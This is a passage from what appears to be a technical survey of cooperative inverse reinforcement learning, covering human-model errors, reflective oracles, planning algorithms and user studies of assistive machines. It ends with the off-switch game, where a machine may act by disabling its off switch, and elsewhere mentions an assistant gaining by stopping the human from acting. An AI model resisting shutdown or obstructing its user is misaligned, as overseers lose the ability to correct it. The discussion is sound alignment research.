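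Hong and colleagues apply their bound to people who misunderstand the dynamics or discount the future too heavily. Skalse and Abate find no useful guarantee for similar errors. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one θ fits the data best. This assumption excludes any Θ that contains both reward functions from the park example, since they fit the same behaviour equally well. In the stew example, the only unknown was how much the woman liked stew, and a small error in the discount factor did little harm.

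Skalse and Abate object that real problems seldom have a unique best fit, and that the condition on c is opaque and largely unexamined. They also think distance in θ is the wrong measure. Doubling every reward can move θ a long way without changing what a person wants, while two very small reward functions can be close together and rank everything in opposite orders. A weakness of their own test is that a single pair of contrived reward functions is enough to make a model fail it. They suggest a designer might avoid some of their negative results by removing such pairs from Θ, as long as the true reward function stays in Θ.

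Neither side's theorems determine how large the errors of ordinary human models are. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), a machine that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality did far worse than one given the person's actual bias. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward without seeing a more distant one. The machine that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one, or better.

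Hong and colleagues found in grid tasks and a lunar-landing game that small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward, including when they used a bias derived from real people's demonstrations. They could measure those errors only because they already knew the true reward in these tasks, so the same method can't be used to check whether Bob values smoking.

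## When human and machine learn about each other: the grain-of-truth problem

Models of human behavior usually treat the way a person acts on her values as fixed. But someone who lives with a machine learns how it reacts and changes what she does. In the block-building task, for example, she has a reason to choose a move that reveals more about what she wants if she expects the machine to learn from her moves. The machine then has to predict a person whose actions depend on her own predictions of the machine.

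### The regress

Suppose the human and the machine each have a list of strategies that the other might follow, and each chooses the best response to those beliefs. If the machine's best response is missing from the human's list, her beliefs about the machine contain no grain of truth. She could add it, but that would change her beliefs and might change her own best response. Her new response might be missing from the machine's list, and adding it there could change the machine's best response again.

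*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this circular dependency the core of the grain-of-truth problem. The solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class of strategies that already contains the best responses of players whose beliefs cover that class. Simulation does not avoid the problem, because if two programs each try to predict the other by running it, every simulation contains another simulation and neither program finishes.

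The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each member positive weight. A class with one strategy per player avoids this problem and still contains a best response for each player if the two strategies are best responses to each other, but then the players have nothing to learn.

#### A small class that works

The class described earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma lies between these extremes. Each strategy in it cooperates until round t or the other player's first defection, then defects forever, and t can be infinite. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

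A player who is sure that the other will defect from round 10 onwards does best by defecting from round 9, which is also a strategy in the class. If she is unsure of t, she should cooperate until the other's defection seems close and likely enough, and then defect first. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so she should too. Her best response is therefore in the class whatever her prior. Two such players either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on.

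Suppose a player gives 80% probability to an opponent who defects from round 10 onwards, and 20% to tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Her best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round 10. If the opponent also defected in round 10, she should keep defecting. If the opponent cooperated, they must be playing tit-for-tat, so she should go back to cooperating and accept one round of punishment.

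This plan is outside the class because the original strategies never return to cooperation and tit-for-tat never defects first. Adding the plan to the class would start the loop again. Leike and colleagues consider this typical, because a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

### Why larger classes seemed impossible

Two lines of work suggested that no large class could succeed. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, players who optimize against sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalized this into a conflict between three conditions:

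- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other, whichever strategies in the class they follow.
- Consistency: each player has a nearly best response in the class.
- Diversity: the class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of two actions.

The theorem also uses a technical condition called purity. Roughly, for every randomized strategy in the class, there must be a deterministic one that takes only actions that the randomized one chooses with at least some fixed probability.

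An example shows why the conditions conflict. Every evening, a person and a machine each choose to cook or wash up, without seeing the other's choice. The evening is worth 2 to both of them if the person cooks and the machine washes up, 1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they choose the same task. Each believes that the other chooses at random, with fixed but unknown odds, and the class contains all such strategies.

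Suppose the machine always cooks. The class also contains a person who always cooks. After enough evenings with her, the machine would predict her correctly, and its best response would be to wash up, which its own strategy never does. Every fixed-odds strategy fails in this way against some partner, whom Nachbar calls its "evil twin". So if the players' beliefs let them learn about any partner in the class, no strategy in the class is a good response to every partner.

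Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the evil twin also harms himself. In the kitchen, a person who keeps cooking beside a machine that always cooks gets nothing either. Players who both respond sensibly to what they learn never keep this up for long, so they don't need to be able to learn it. Norman requires only that players can learn the play that results when both choose nearly best responses. He shows that this is compatible with broad classes in many coordination games. The problem remains when players discount the future heavily, and in games of conflict such as matching pennies.

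That is good news for CIRL, where both players want the same thing. But Norman assumes that each player knows their own payoffs, and a CIRL machine doesn't know its own.

The other impossibility result comes from uncertainty about payoffs. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

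Wyeth and colleagues explain the argument with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. Suppose the first player also gets a bonus of 0.01 for showing heads. She is then indifferent between heads and tails only if the other player shows heads with probability exactly 0.495. At any other probability, she has one best choice and no reason to randomize. If the bonus can be any real number in some range, an exact tie has probability zero, so rational players almost never randomize. But if they don't randomize and can predict each other, each can exploit the other's next move, and acting on a prediction changes the opponent's behaviour, so the prediction fails.

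A CIRL machine is also uncertain about payoffs, but it has no opponent to exploit. When both players share one payoff, at least one optimal pair of strategies involves no randomizing, so neither player has to be exactly indifferent. The result is still an obstacle to a general solution, because a class that works for every game has to work for matching pennies.

### Reflective oracles

The general solution relies on an imaginary device. In computability theory, an oracle answers questions that a program could not settle by itself. A reflective oracle answers one type of question: on input x, does program T output 1 with a probability greater than p? T can toss coins, and it can also consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers must remain correct when programs act on them. The rules are:

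- If the probability is above p, the answer is yes.
- If it is below p, the answer is no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Some programs run forever without any output. The oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, and does so in the same way for every program that queries it.

#### The program that does the opposite

The third rule handles a contrary program. The program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

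The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the program would never output 1, and also if it always answered no, because the program would always output 1. Most random answers fail too. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the second rule would then require the oracle to always answer no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes with probability ½. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

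#### From predictions to best responses

A player with access to the oracle can find a best response without simulating anyone.

1. *Predict one strategy.* To find the probability that a program will cook tonight, the player asks whether it is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers are enough to get within a thousandth. The player never runs the other program, which avoids the loop.

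2. *Combine the predictions.* The player's beliefs are a weighted average over all programs that can consult the oracle. A program with the same oracle can compute a suitable version of that average.

3. *Choose an action.* Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, cooking is worth 0.7 to the player and washing up 0.4. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65 and asks the oracle whether this is above ½. A yes means that cooking is better. If the two are equally good, the probability is exactly ½ and the oracle may answer at random, but then either choice is fine.

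The best response is therefore also a program that consults the oracle, and it belongs to the class the player started with. The regress had seemed to rule out such a fixed point.

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed how to approximate one. Their procedure assigns answers to the first k questions with a precision of 2⁻ᵏ, then runs the programs involved for k steps and checks for contradictions. If it can't extend its answers to the next question, it goes back and changes earlier ones. The answers converge, which makes the oracle limit-computable, but there is no way to tell when they are close to their final values.

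The class escapes both impossibility results. It violates Nachbar's purity condition because it contains a randomized strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program on a list of all programs. No deterministic strategy in the class always takes actions that this randomized strategy might take. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that can vary over all real numbers, which the class does not allow because it is countable. The oracle's freedom in handling programs that never finish can even make two actions exactly equal in value, so players do randomize.

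### What the solutions guarantee

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that the class contains every computable strategy, along with the Bayes-optimal strategies for a wide range of priors over the class. A player can therefore give positive weight to opponents that are as powerful as itself and reason the same way. They also proved that if all players know each other's strategies, the class contains a set of strategies that are best responses to each other, even after unexpected moves.

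#### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with two players who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three but could win them all by always showing heads. The second wins one round in three but could win every round by learning the first player's pattern.

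Neither player departs from its routine, because each thinks it highly likely that doing so would lead to zero reward forever. Both priors include the truth, and both players correctly predict the results of the actions they take. But they never test what would happen if they did anything else, so play never approaches a Nash equilibrium. A household machine could get stuck in the same way if it were nearly certain that any change of routine would be disastrous.

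Thompson sampling prevents the deadlock because a player using it tries actions that a Bayes-optimal player would avoid. Leike and colleagues proved that if every player uses Thompson sampling, then for any ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response converges to 1. This holds in any computable game, even if the players don't initially know that the others exist.

The guarantee has two limits. The players may still be wrong about situations that never arise, and the guarantee compares a player only with the best that anyone could do from the present situation. A machine that throws out someone's irreplaceable boxes while exploring can still meet this standard by doing as well as possible without them.

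#### Corrections and additions

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved the original problem. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns Bayes-optimal players in a known repeated game, but the 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games. It suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it did not construct the necessary class of strategies or prove this. It also wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

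The newer paper constructs the class and proves the missing result. If the players know the repeated game and have suitable priors over the class, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium without artificial exploration. So in matching pennies, players who care little about the future both end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. The paper also extends the oracles to more than two actions and constructs a player that is uncertain even about its own strategy.

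All players must share the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents. They suggest it may be more reasonable for cooperative groups, such as members of a common culture. A person and her machine might qualify, but the assumption partly replaces the coordinator in the original CIRL proof. Both players have to settle the same open questions in the same way, and the theory does not explain how they come to do so.

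Meulemans and colleagues offer an alternative to the reflective oracle. Their agents predict their own actions together with everything else, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent. They prove that there is a prediction method, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can make consistent predictions about universes in which other agents use the same method. Its prior includes all computable universes and favours simple ones.

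This changes the equilibrium as well as the proof, because an agent's own choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because it expects the copy to make the same choice, whereas both players defect in a Nash equilibrium of that game. In general, the agents converge to behaviour that is nearly best given their own beliefs, including beliefs about how their choices relate to those of others. Two copies of an AI system may well be similar enough for this reasoning to apply, but it is less clear how much a machine's choice reveals about a person's.

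### A convergence theorem for CIRL

The 2016 result also leads to a convergence theorem for a general form of CIRL. The person and the machine each see only their own observations, and neither sees the other's actions directly. Only the person sees the reward. It can be determined from the machine's history, but only by someone who knows θ. The machine's prior over reward functions includes the true one.

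The machine can't observe the reward, so it maximizes the belief reward instead. For each round, this is the average of the rewards that the candidate reward functions assign, weighted by the probability the machine gives each function. If a clean kitchen is worth 1 under a hypothesis with a probability of 0.7 and nothing under the alternative, the belief reward for cleaning it is 0.7, whichever hypothesis is true.

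The theorem needs two main assumptions:

- *An asymptotically optimal human.* In every environment in the oracle class, the expected gap between what she achieves and the best she could achieve from that point shrinks to zero.
- *Teachability.* Take any policy the machine might follow. If the value the machine's beliefs give it keeps differing from its true value by more than ε, then the person keeps falling short of her own best by more than ε. In other words, if the machine remains wrong, she must be missing a worthwhile way to correct it.

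If both assumptions hold and the human's strategy is in the oracle class, the machine has a policy under which the two players' behaviour converges in probability to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0.

#### The proof

1. The machine uses Thompson sampling to maximize the belief reward. This policy is in the oracle class, so each player faces an environment that the class contains, and both have a grain of truth.

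2. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, and the first assumption says the same of the human. By the 2016 theorem, the probability that both are within ε of a best response therefore converges to 1. But the machine is so far only responding well to the belief reward, which may be wrong.

3. If the machine's valuations stayed wrong, teachability would mean that the human kept missing a better strategy. The first assumption rules that out, so the value that the machine's beliefs give to any policy approaches its true value.

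4. These results link the machine's actual performance to the best possible, where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero:

true value of the best policy
≈ value of that policy under the machine's beliefs
≤ highest value of any policy under those beliefs
≈ value of the machine's own policy under those beliefs
≈ true value of the machine's own policy
≤ true value of the best policy.

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so the machine's true performance must approach it. For example, suppose the machine's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most 0.05, and the estimate for its own policy is 0.02 below the highest estimate. Its true loss is then at most 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.12.

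Step 3 needs slightly more than the assumptions provide. The first assumption makes the human's expected loss shrink to zero, but she could still make large mistakes infinitely often if they became rare enough. Teachability as stated would then allow the machine to stay wrong all the time. It is enough to require that her loss exceed ε in every round where the machine's error does. Her large losses become ever less likely, so the machine's large errors do too.

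### What the assumptions leave out

The first assumption is demanding because the person must learn to act almost optimally in every environment in the class, yet one reason to build a machine that learns her values is that it may be far more capable than she is. One defence is that she will have the machine's help, and only needs to use that help to get as much of what she wants as she can. But more help would not necessarily stop Alice from procrastinating or Bob from smoking.

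Teachability can fail even when the machine serves someone perfectly. Suppose the machine always takes her to her favourite restaurant, worth 0.9 to her, and believes that her second choice is worth 0.3 when it is really worth 0.6. She has no reason to correct the mistake, because it doesn't change where the machine takes her. Teachability covers every policy, including always going to the second restaurant, so the assumption is false here. A weaker version would cover only errors that affect what the machine does.

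The assumption also depends on three things, any of which could fail. The person must have some action that would inform the machine, the machine must interpret that action correctly, and its behaviour must change soon enough to make the effort worthwhile. If the machine's model of the person is wrong, it may misinterpret what she does. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every situation, she has no action that would distinguish them.

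#### If the true reward is missing

Suppose a person cares about noise at night, but every reward function in the machine's prior ignores it. The machine runs the dishwasher at midnight and assigns this routine a value of 1, while the routine's true value to her is 0.6. She can sigh, shut the door or complain, but the machine will interpret all of it as evidence about the values it does consider. If nothing she does can change the routine, she is already doing as well as she can, but the machine's valuation is still 0.4 too high. Teachability is then false, so the theorem no longer applies.

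The assumption that the human can teach the machine has no basis unless the prior contains her reward function or another that gives each policy the same value as hers does. The theorem therefore shows what happens if the machine can learn her values, but does not establish whether it can.

#### No reward for learning

The belief reward also removes an advantage of CIRL. In the attic example, a CIRL machine has a reason to ask before it clears anything. The belief reward gives the machine no extra reward for actions that would reveal the human's true reward function, even if knowing it would lead to a better decision. Thompson sampling makes the machine explore, but only to learn how the world behaves. The human has to teach it her values, so the theorem must assume that she can and that it will be worth her while.

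#### A poor equilibrium

Convergence to a Nash equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a good result. In the kitchen, the players might settle into an arrangement where the machine cooks and the person washes up, which is worth 1 to each of them every evening. The opposite arrangement is worth 2 to each, but if either one switched tasks alone, both would get 0, so each is already giving a best response. The machine may know her values exactly and still be stuck with half of what the two could achieve. To rule out such outcomes, one would also have to prove that the equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other.

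### Two separate problems

The oracle class lets two players each give positive weight to the other's actual strategy, even while both are learning. In the general theorems of 2016, each player sees its own reward, so learning to predict its observations includes learning to predict its rewards. A CIRL machine doesn't see the reward, so it could correctly predict that the person will shut her bedroom door every night when the dishwasher starts and still have no hypothesis under which the noise matters to her.

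Including the right values among those the machine considers doesn't solve the strategic problem either. In the block-building task, the machine considers the right shape but can still build the wrong one. It would help if the machine modeled the person as choosing her moves to inform it, but she can do that well only if she knows how the machine will interpret them.

In a household, the strategic problem may be easier than the problem of learning the human's values. Wyeth and colleagues note that human reasoning has limits, so a chain of "she thinks that it thinks" must stop somewhere. If her way of learning and choosing is computable, a prior over all computable strategies gives it positive weight, and the machine can learn to predict her without a reflective oracle. Only the machine's own prior has to contain the truth for this to work, though she might never form accurate beliefs about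 the machine and the two might never reach an equilibrium. A universal prior over value functions does not similarly guarantee that the machine will learn her values.

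## Computing the machine's policy and testing it with people

Early CIRL programs could compute strategies exactly for only two or three possible goals. Later programs can handle far more, and researchers have tested a few of them with people.

### Planning for every possible goal at once

The cost comes from the coordinator in the original proof, whose choice in each round includes a rule for the human that covers every θ. If the human has |A_H| possible actions and the machine has |A_R|, the number of options is

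|A_R| × |A_H|^|Θ|.

Suppose a person and a machine cook together, and in each round each can add one of three ingredients or wait. The coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 options if there are two possible recipes, and over four million if there are ten. Exact planning methods also take time that grows exponentially with the number of options, so they could not solve even small games.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this growth. An exact planner works backwards from the last round, so at each earlier round it already has the machine's planned response to anything the human might do. Because the human knows θ and sees the state, the planner can calculate what each of her actions would lead to for each θ and keep the best one, without searching through whole rules. With ten recipes and four actions,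 this takes 40 calculations for each machine plan, while the old method searched about a million rules.

Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. Their method also works for a person who makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends only on its expected value to her, as in the Boltzmann model.

In a cooking task with two ingredients, the old method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and ran out of memory at four. The new method solved the task with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. That was a large gain in 2018, but six recipes are still few, and planning with hidden information remains intractable in general. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since found efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, but these guarantee only a fraction of the best possible result.

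### Two ways to read the same action

The right policy also depends on how the machine interprets what the person does. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, compared a literal interpretation, in which the person pursues her goal without considering what the machine might learn from her, with a pedagogic one, in which she chooses her actions partly to teach the machine.

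The pedagogic reading is circular. How useful an action is to her depends on how the machine will update its belief, and the right update depends on how likely she was to take that action. Fisac and colleagues express this with a version of the Boltzmann model:

P(a | s, b; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a; θ))

Here b is the machine's current belief, and Q includes the benefit of changing that belief. In each round, the planner searches for a fixed point, where the action probabilities lead to belief updates that produce the same probabilities.

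In their example, a person wants soup but the machine believes she wants salad. She waits for one turn. A machine using the pedagogic reading infers soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, while a machine using the literal reading never infers what she wants. With four recipes and a simulated person with a β of 5, the pair cooked the right meal 97% of the time under the pedagogic solution and 46% under the literal one. With a β of 1, the figures were 29% and 24%. In both solutions the simulated person behaved exactly as the machine assumed, so these figures don't show what happens when the machine uses the wrong reading.

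The meaning of a signal also depends on which goals the machine considers. In one of Malik and colleagues' tasks, the person wants either soup or a sandwich. She adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, so waiting rules out soup. She can use this signal only if she knows which recipes are on the machine's list. If she waits because she wants a dish that isn't on the list, or because she has gone to answer the door, the machine will still infer that she wants a sandwich.

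### Which reading does more harm when it is wrong

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes either surface equally often, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass. If the robot starts from even odds and sees her take the pavement, it should raise its probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds if she is literal, and to one if she is teaching. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person will therefore be less sure than it should be, while one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher will be certain that grass is forbidden when it may be allowed.

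They proved that in any game with a shared payoff, the four possible pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, though neighbouring pairs can tie:

- *A teacher and a pedagogic machine.* This machine is the best response to a teacher.
- *A teacher and a literal machine.* By definition, a teacher does at least as well with a literal machine as a literal person would.
- *A literal person and a literal machine.* This machine is the best response to a literal person.
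- *A literal person and a pedagogic machine.* This can't beat the pairing above, because the machine is responding to the wrong kind of person.

For example, if the robot starts with an 80% probability that grass is allowed, the four pairs guess correctly 100%, 80%, 80% and 60% of the time.

Milli and Dragan then used recorded demonstrations from 60 people moving around a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic machine did significantly worse with literal people than the literal machine did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal machine also did slightly better than the pedagogic machine with people who were trying to teach, though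 not significantly.

One reason may be that people asked to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic machine's accuracy fell only to 90%, still better than the literal machine's. So the people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

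Giving the pedagogic machine a model that predicted people better made no difference. Milli and Dragan show that better predictions can even make inference worse. In their example of nine observations, the first model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the second does, but gives the true goals a probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. The first model is good at predicting an action that only one goal could produce, but that action identifies the goal under either model. The second model is better on the one ambiguous action. A designer who chooses a human model by its predictive accuracy could therefore choose one that is worse at inferring goals.

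A small pilot study by Malik and colleagues was more favorable to the pedagogic reading. Twelve people, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with both kinds of machine. The pedagogic one succeeded more often overall, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08), and it had a clear advantage only when there were five possible recipes. Ten of the twelve preferred it, though they knew which machine was designed for users who teach it, which may have influenced their answers. Many said they had behaved the same way with both machines, and one had tried to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible with each.

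The person's behavior may matter more than how the machine interprets it. In Malik and colleagues' simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated person taught, averaged over four types of machine. When she acted literally, they succeeded 70% of the time if she was rational and 41% if she made mistakes. Milli and Dragan accordingly suggest building machines that are easier to teach.

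#### A reply in favour of the pedagogic reading

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answered this criticism in July 2026 with the block-building task described earlier. In that task, if a literal machine's prior for the right shape is below one third, nothing the person does in one round can correct it. Each player has one block left to place, either on top or at the side. Wherever the person puts hers, the machine puts its own in the other position, and they build the wrong shape even though the machine's prior included the right one.

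Their solution needs one round of reasoning about each other. The machine works out what a literal person would do and how a literal machine would respond. It then works out what a person would do if she anticipated that response, and interprets her actual move on that basis. They prove that this gives an optimal pair of strategies for perfectly rational players if two conditions hold:

- No action is the best signal for more than one goal.
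- Signalling costs nothing: for every goal, the pair does as well as if the machine had known the goal from the start.

The second condition rules out many games, including the paperclip example, where the person gives up 0.02 on her own items to show the machine what to make. But a program can check both conditions quickly, in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each player.

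Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculation, using two shapes and no human participants. When the simulated person was reliable enough, the machine became almost certain of the right shape from any starting belief, but the reliability required rises steeply as the prior on that shape falls. If the person expects a literal machine that chooses with an inverse temperature of 1, the paper's formulas imply that the right shape becomes the likelier one at a reliability (β) of about 1.7 from a prior of 0.25, and about 270 from a prior of 0.01. The signal works only because someone who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top. At a prior of 0.01, doing so would gain her just 0.017 of a block's reward, and few people would choose precisely enough for so small a difference to matter.

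They also argue that the pedagogic reading gives the person more control over the outcome even if it describes her badly. Their task supports this up to a point. Suppose the machine gives her shape a prior of 0.25, and she builds without thinking about the machine. She puts her block at the side because that is her only good move. Under perfect rationality, the pedagogic machine then builds the right shape, while the literal machine builds the wrong one. But a literal person who wants the other shape also puts her block at the side half the time, and the pedagogic machine then gets her goal wrong.

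Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds here, but it weights each goal by its prior probability, so it depends on the prior matching how often people want each goal. If more than a third of people want the shape that is unlikely under the prior, the pedagogic machine is right more often, even if none of them teach. The choice between the two readings therefore depends both on how people behave and on how far the designer trusts the prior.

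### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

The Minecraft task of Laidlaw and colleagues has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and 20,000 human actions. Under the original reduction, the coordinator would have had to choose among 20,000 to the power of 10⁴⁰⁰ rules. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this by fixing a model of the human in advance and computing only the machine's best response to it, so the quality of the assistant depends heavily on that model.

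#### The human model

They recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of the sessions an experienced player helped without being able to see the plan. They then compared eight models of how a person builds a given house, and the main types did very differently:

| Model | Prediction error per action (lower is better) | Share of the house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, close to Boltzmann-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
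| Imitation of the recorded actions | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model closest to Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption in this field, was by far the worst at predicting people. Pure imitation predicted them best, but its small errors built up and it worked too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model, which searches ahead for rewarding actions but favours those that people tended to take. Its search assumes that the other player does nothing, so the simulated person doesn't plan to teach the machine, although she may copy teaching habits from the recordings.

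#### The search

The AssistanceZero algorithm trains a neural network that takes the history of the game and produces four outputs: promising actions for the machine, the expected future reward, the person's likely next action, and the probability of each type of block at each point in the finished house. It combines the network with a tree search like the one the program AlphaZero used for chess and Go. The search tries an action, draws a human response from the network's predictions, scores the result against the predicted house, and repeats this many times.

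Each correct change to the building earns one point and each wrong one loses a point. Because the points add up, the machine can score an action from the separate probabilities for each location, without listing every possible house. Separate probabilities would not be enough for someone who wanted a door in either the north or the south wall, but not both.

#### The comparisons

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns directly from rewards. An untrained assistant that doesn't know the goal places most blocks wrongly, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. The best version built 7% of the house, and it needed a reward that counted only the assistant's own blocks. They warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from acting. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced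 the human's actions from 200 to 158.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant roughly as companies train chatbots. It first learned to predict the builder in 10,000 simulated sessions, and then to imitate the expert human helper. Working with the combined human model, it built 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. But the expert was recorded in only nine sessions, so the result is weak evidence of what imitation could achieve with plenty of data. They did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought was hard to apply to this game.

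Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper, in varying orders and without being told which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

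Participants particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When a person broke one or two of several blocks it had placed wrongly, it removed the rest. This is good evidence that a machine can learn a goal from people while it helps them, at least when the goal is a house on its grid. But each person built only one house with each assistant, so the study can't show how people and the machine would adapt to each other over months.

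### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a similar game for language models, in which messages are the actions and θ is a written description of a task. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the user, because the judge would know the task.

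*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a game of this kind for an assistant called REVOIR, which can talk to the user and act in an outside environment. Θ is a set of intents in ordinary language. As in the Minecraft work, the designers fix a user model and the assistant plans its best response to it. They deliberately made the simulated user in their tests differ from REVOIR's user model, so the assistant has to cope with some error in that model. This is a harder test than Fisac and colleagues set, but the model and the simulator are both programs, and real people may differ from both in the same way.

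A sentence can describe almost any intent, so in principle Θ leaves out very little. But a program can only weigh the intents that it or its designers have written down, and Ma and colleagues' method did much worse when a language model had to write the list.

Another approach does without a set of goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that doesn't try to infer what the user wants. It learns to write the longest continuation of her text or code to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and leaves the less predictable decisions to her. This removes the risk that Θ omits her goal. But the assistant can still write something predictable that she doesn't want, and it can't take over the parts of the work that are particular to her. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' baselines similarly acted only when it was confident about the human's next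 move, and it built just 2% of the house. Routine code may well be more predictable than house building.

### Where the goals in the tests came from

In most of these tests, the designers made sure that the machine's set of goals contained the true one:

| Test | Who acted | Goals the machine considered | Source of the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Simulated people | 4 recipes | One of the 4 |
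| Malik and colleagues, pilot study | 12 people | 2 to 5 recipes | Drawn at random from the same list |
| Milli and Dragan | 60 people | 8 reward functions | One of the 8 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, user study | 16 people | About 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements of blocks | A house from a separate test set, small enough for the grid |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Simulated people | 2 shapes | One of the 2 |

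REVOIR's game makes the same assumption, since it defines the user's intent as a member of Θ.

The Minecraft study comes closest to an exception, because AssistanceZero had never seen the participants' houses in training. But its network gives every type of block some probability at every location, so any house that fits on the grid is possible. The study therefore tested whether the machine could find an unfamiliar goal within Θ. No participant had a goal outside Θ, such as a house too big for the grid.

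Researchers have good reason to assign goals, because they can't measure how often a machine is right without knowing the right answer. But this meant every participant knew exactly what to aim for, and experimenters paid some of them to aim for it. We therefore can't learn much from the results about people who are still working out what they want, or who want something no designer thought of.

Researchers could test a machine whose list of goals leaves out the participant's goal, while still knowing what that goal is. They could take soup off the list, ask a participant to make soup, and see whether the machine asks questions, holds back or confidently makes a sandwich. None of the studies in the table did this. The test could also measure what the participant can do about a mistake, such as whether she can stop the machine by taking the bread away.

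## Whether the machine accepts correction when its prior is wrong

If a machine has learned the wrong goal, its user can still try to switch it off. Supporters of CIRL hope that a machine uncertain about what she wants will let her, because her wish to stop it is evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the question to a single decision. A machine is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine has three options:

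- *Act.* It goes ahead without asking, if necessary by disabling its off switch, and she gets U.
- *Defer.* It proposes the action and waits. She either lets it go ahead and gets U, or switches it off and gets 0.
- *Switch itself off.* She gets 0.

Suppose the action is to fell an old tree in her garden. The machine thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that she would enjoy the extra light, which makes felling worth 10, and a probability of 0.2 that she loves the tree, which makes it worth −20. If she always decides correctly, the options compare as follows:

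acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

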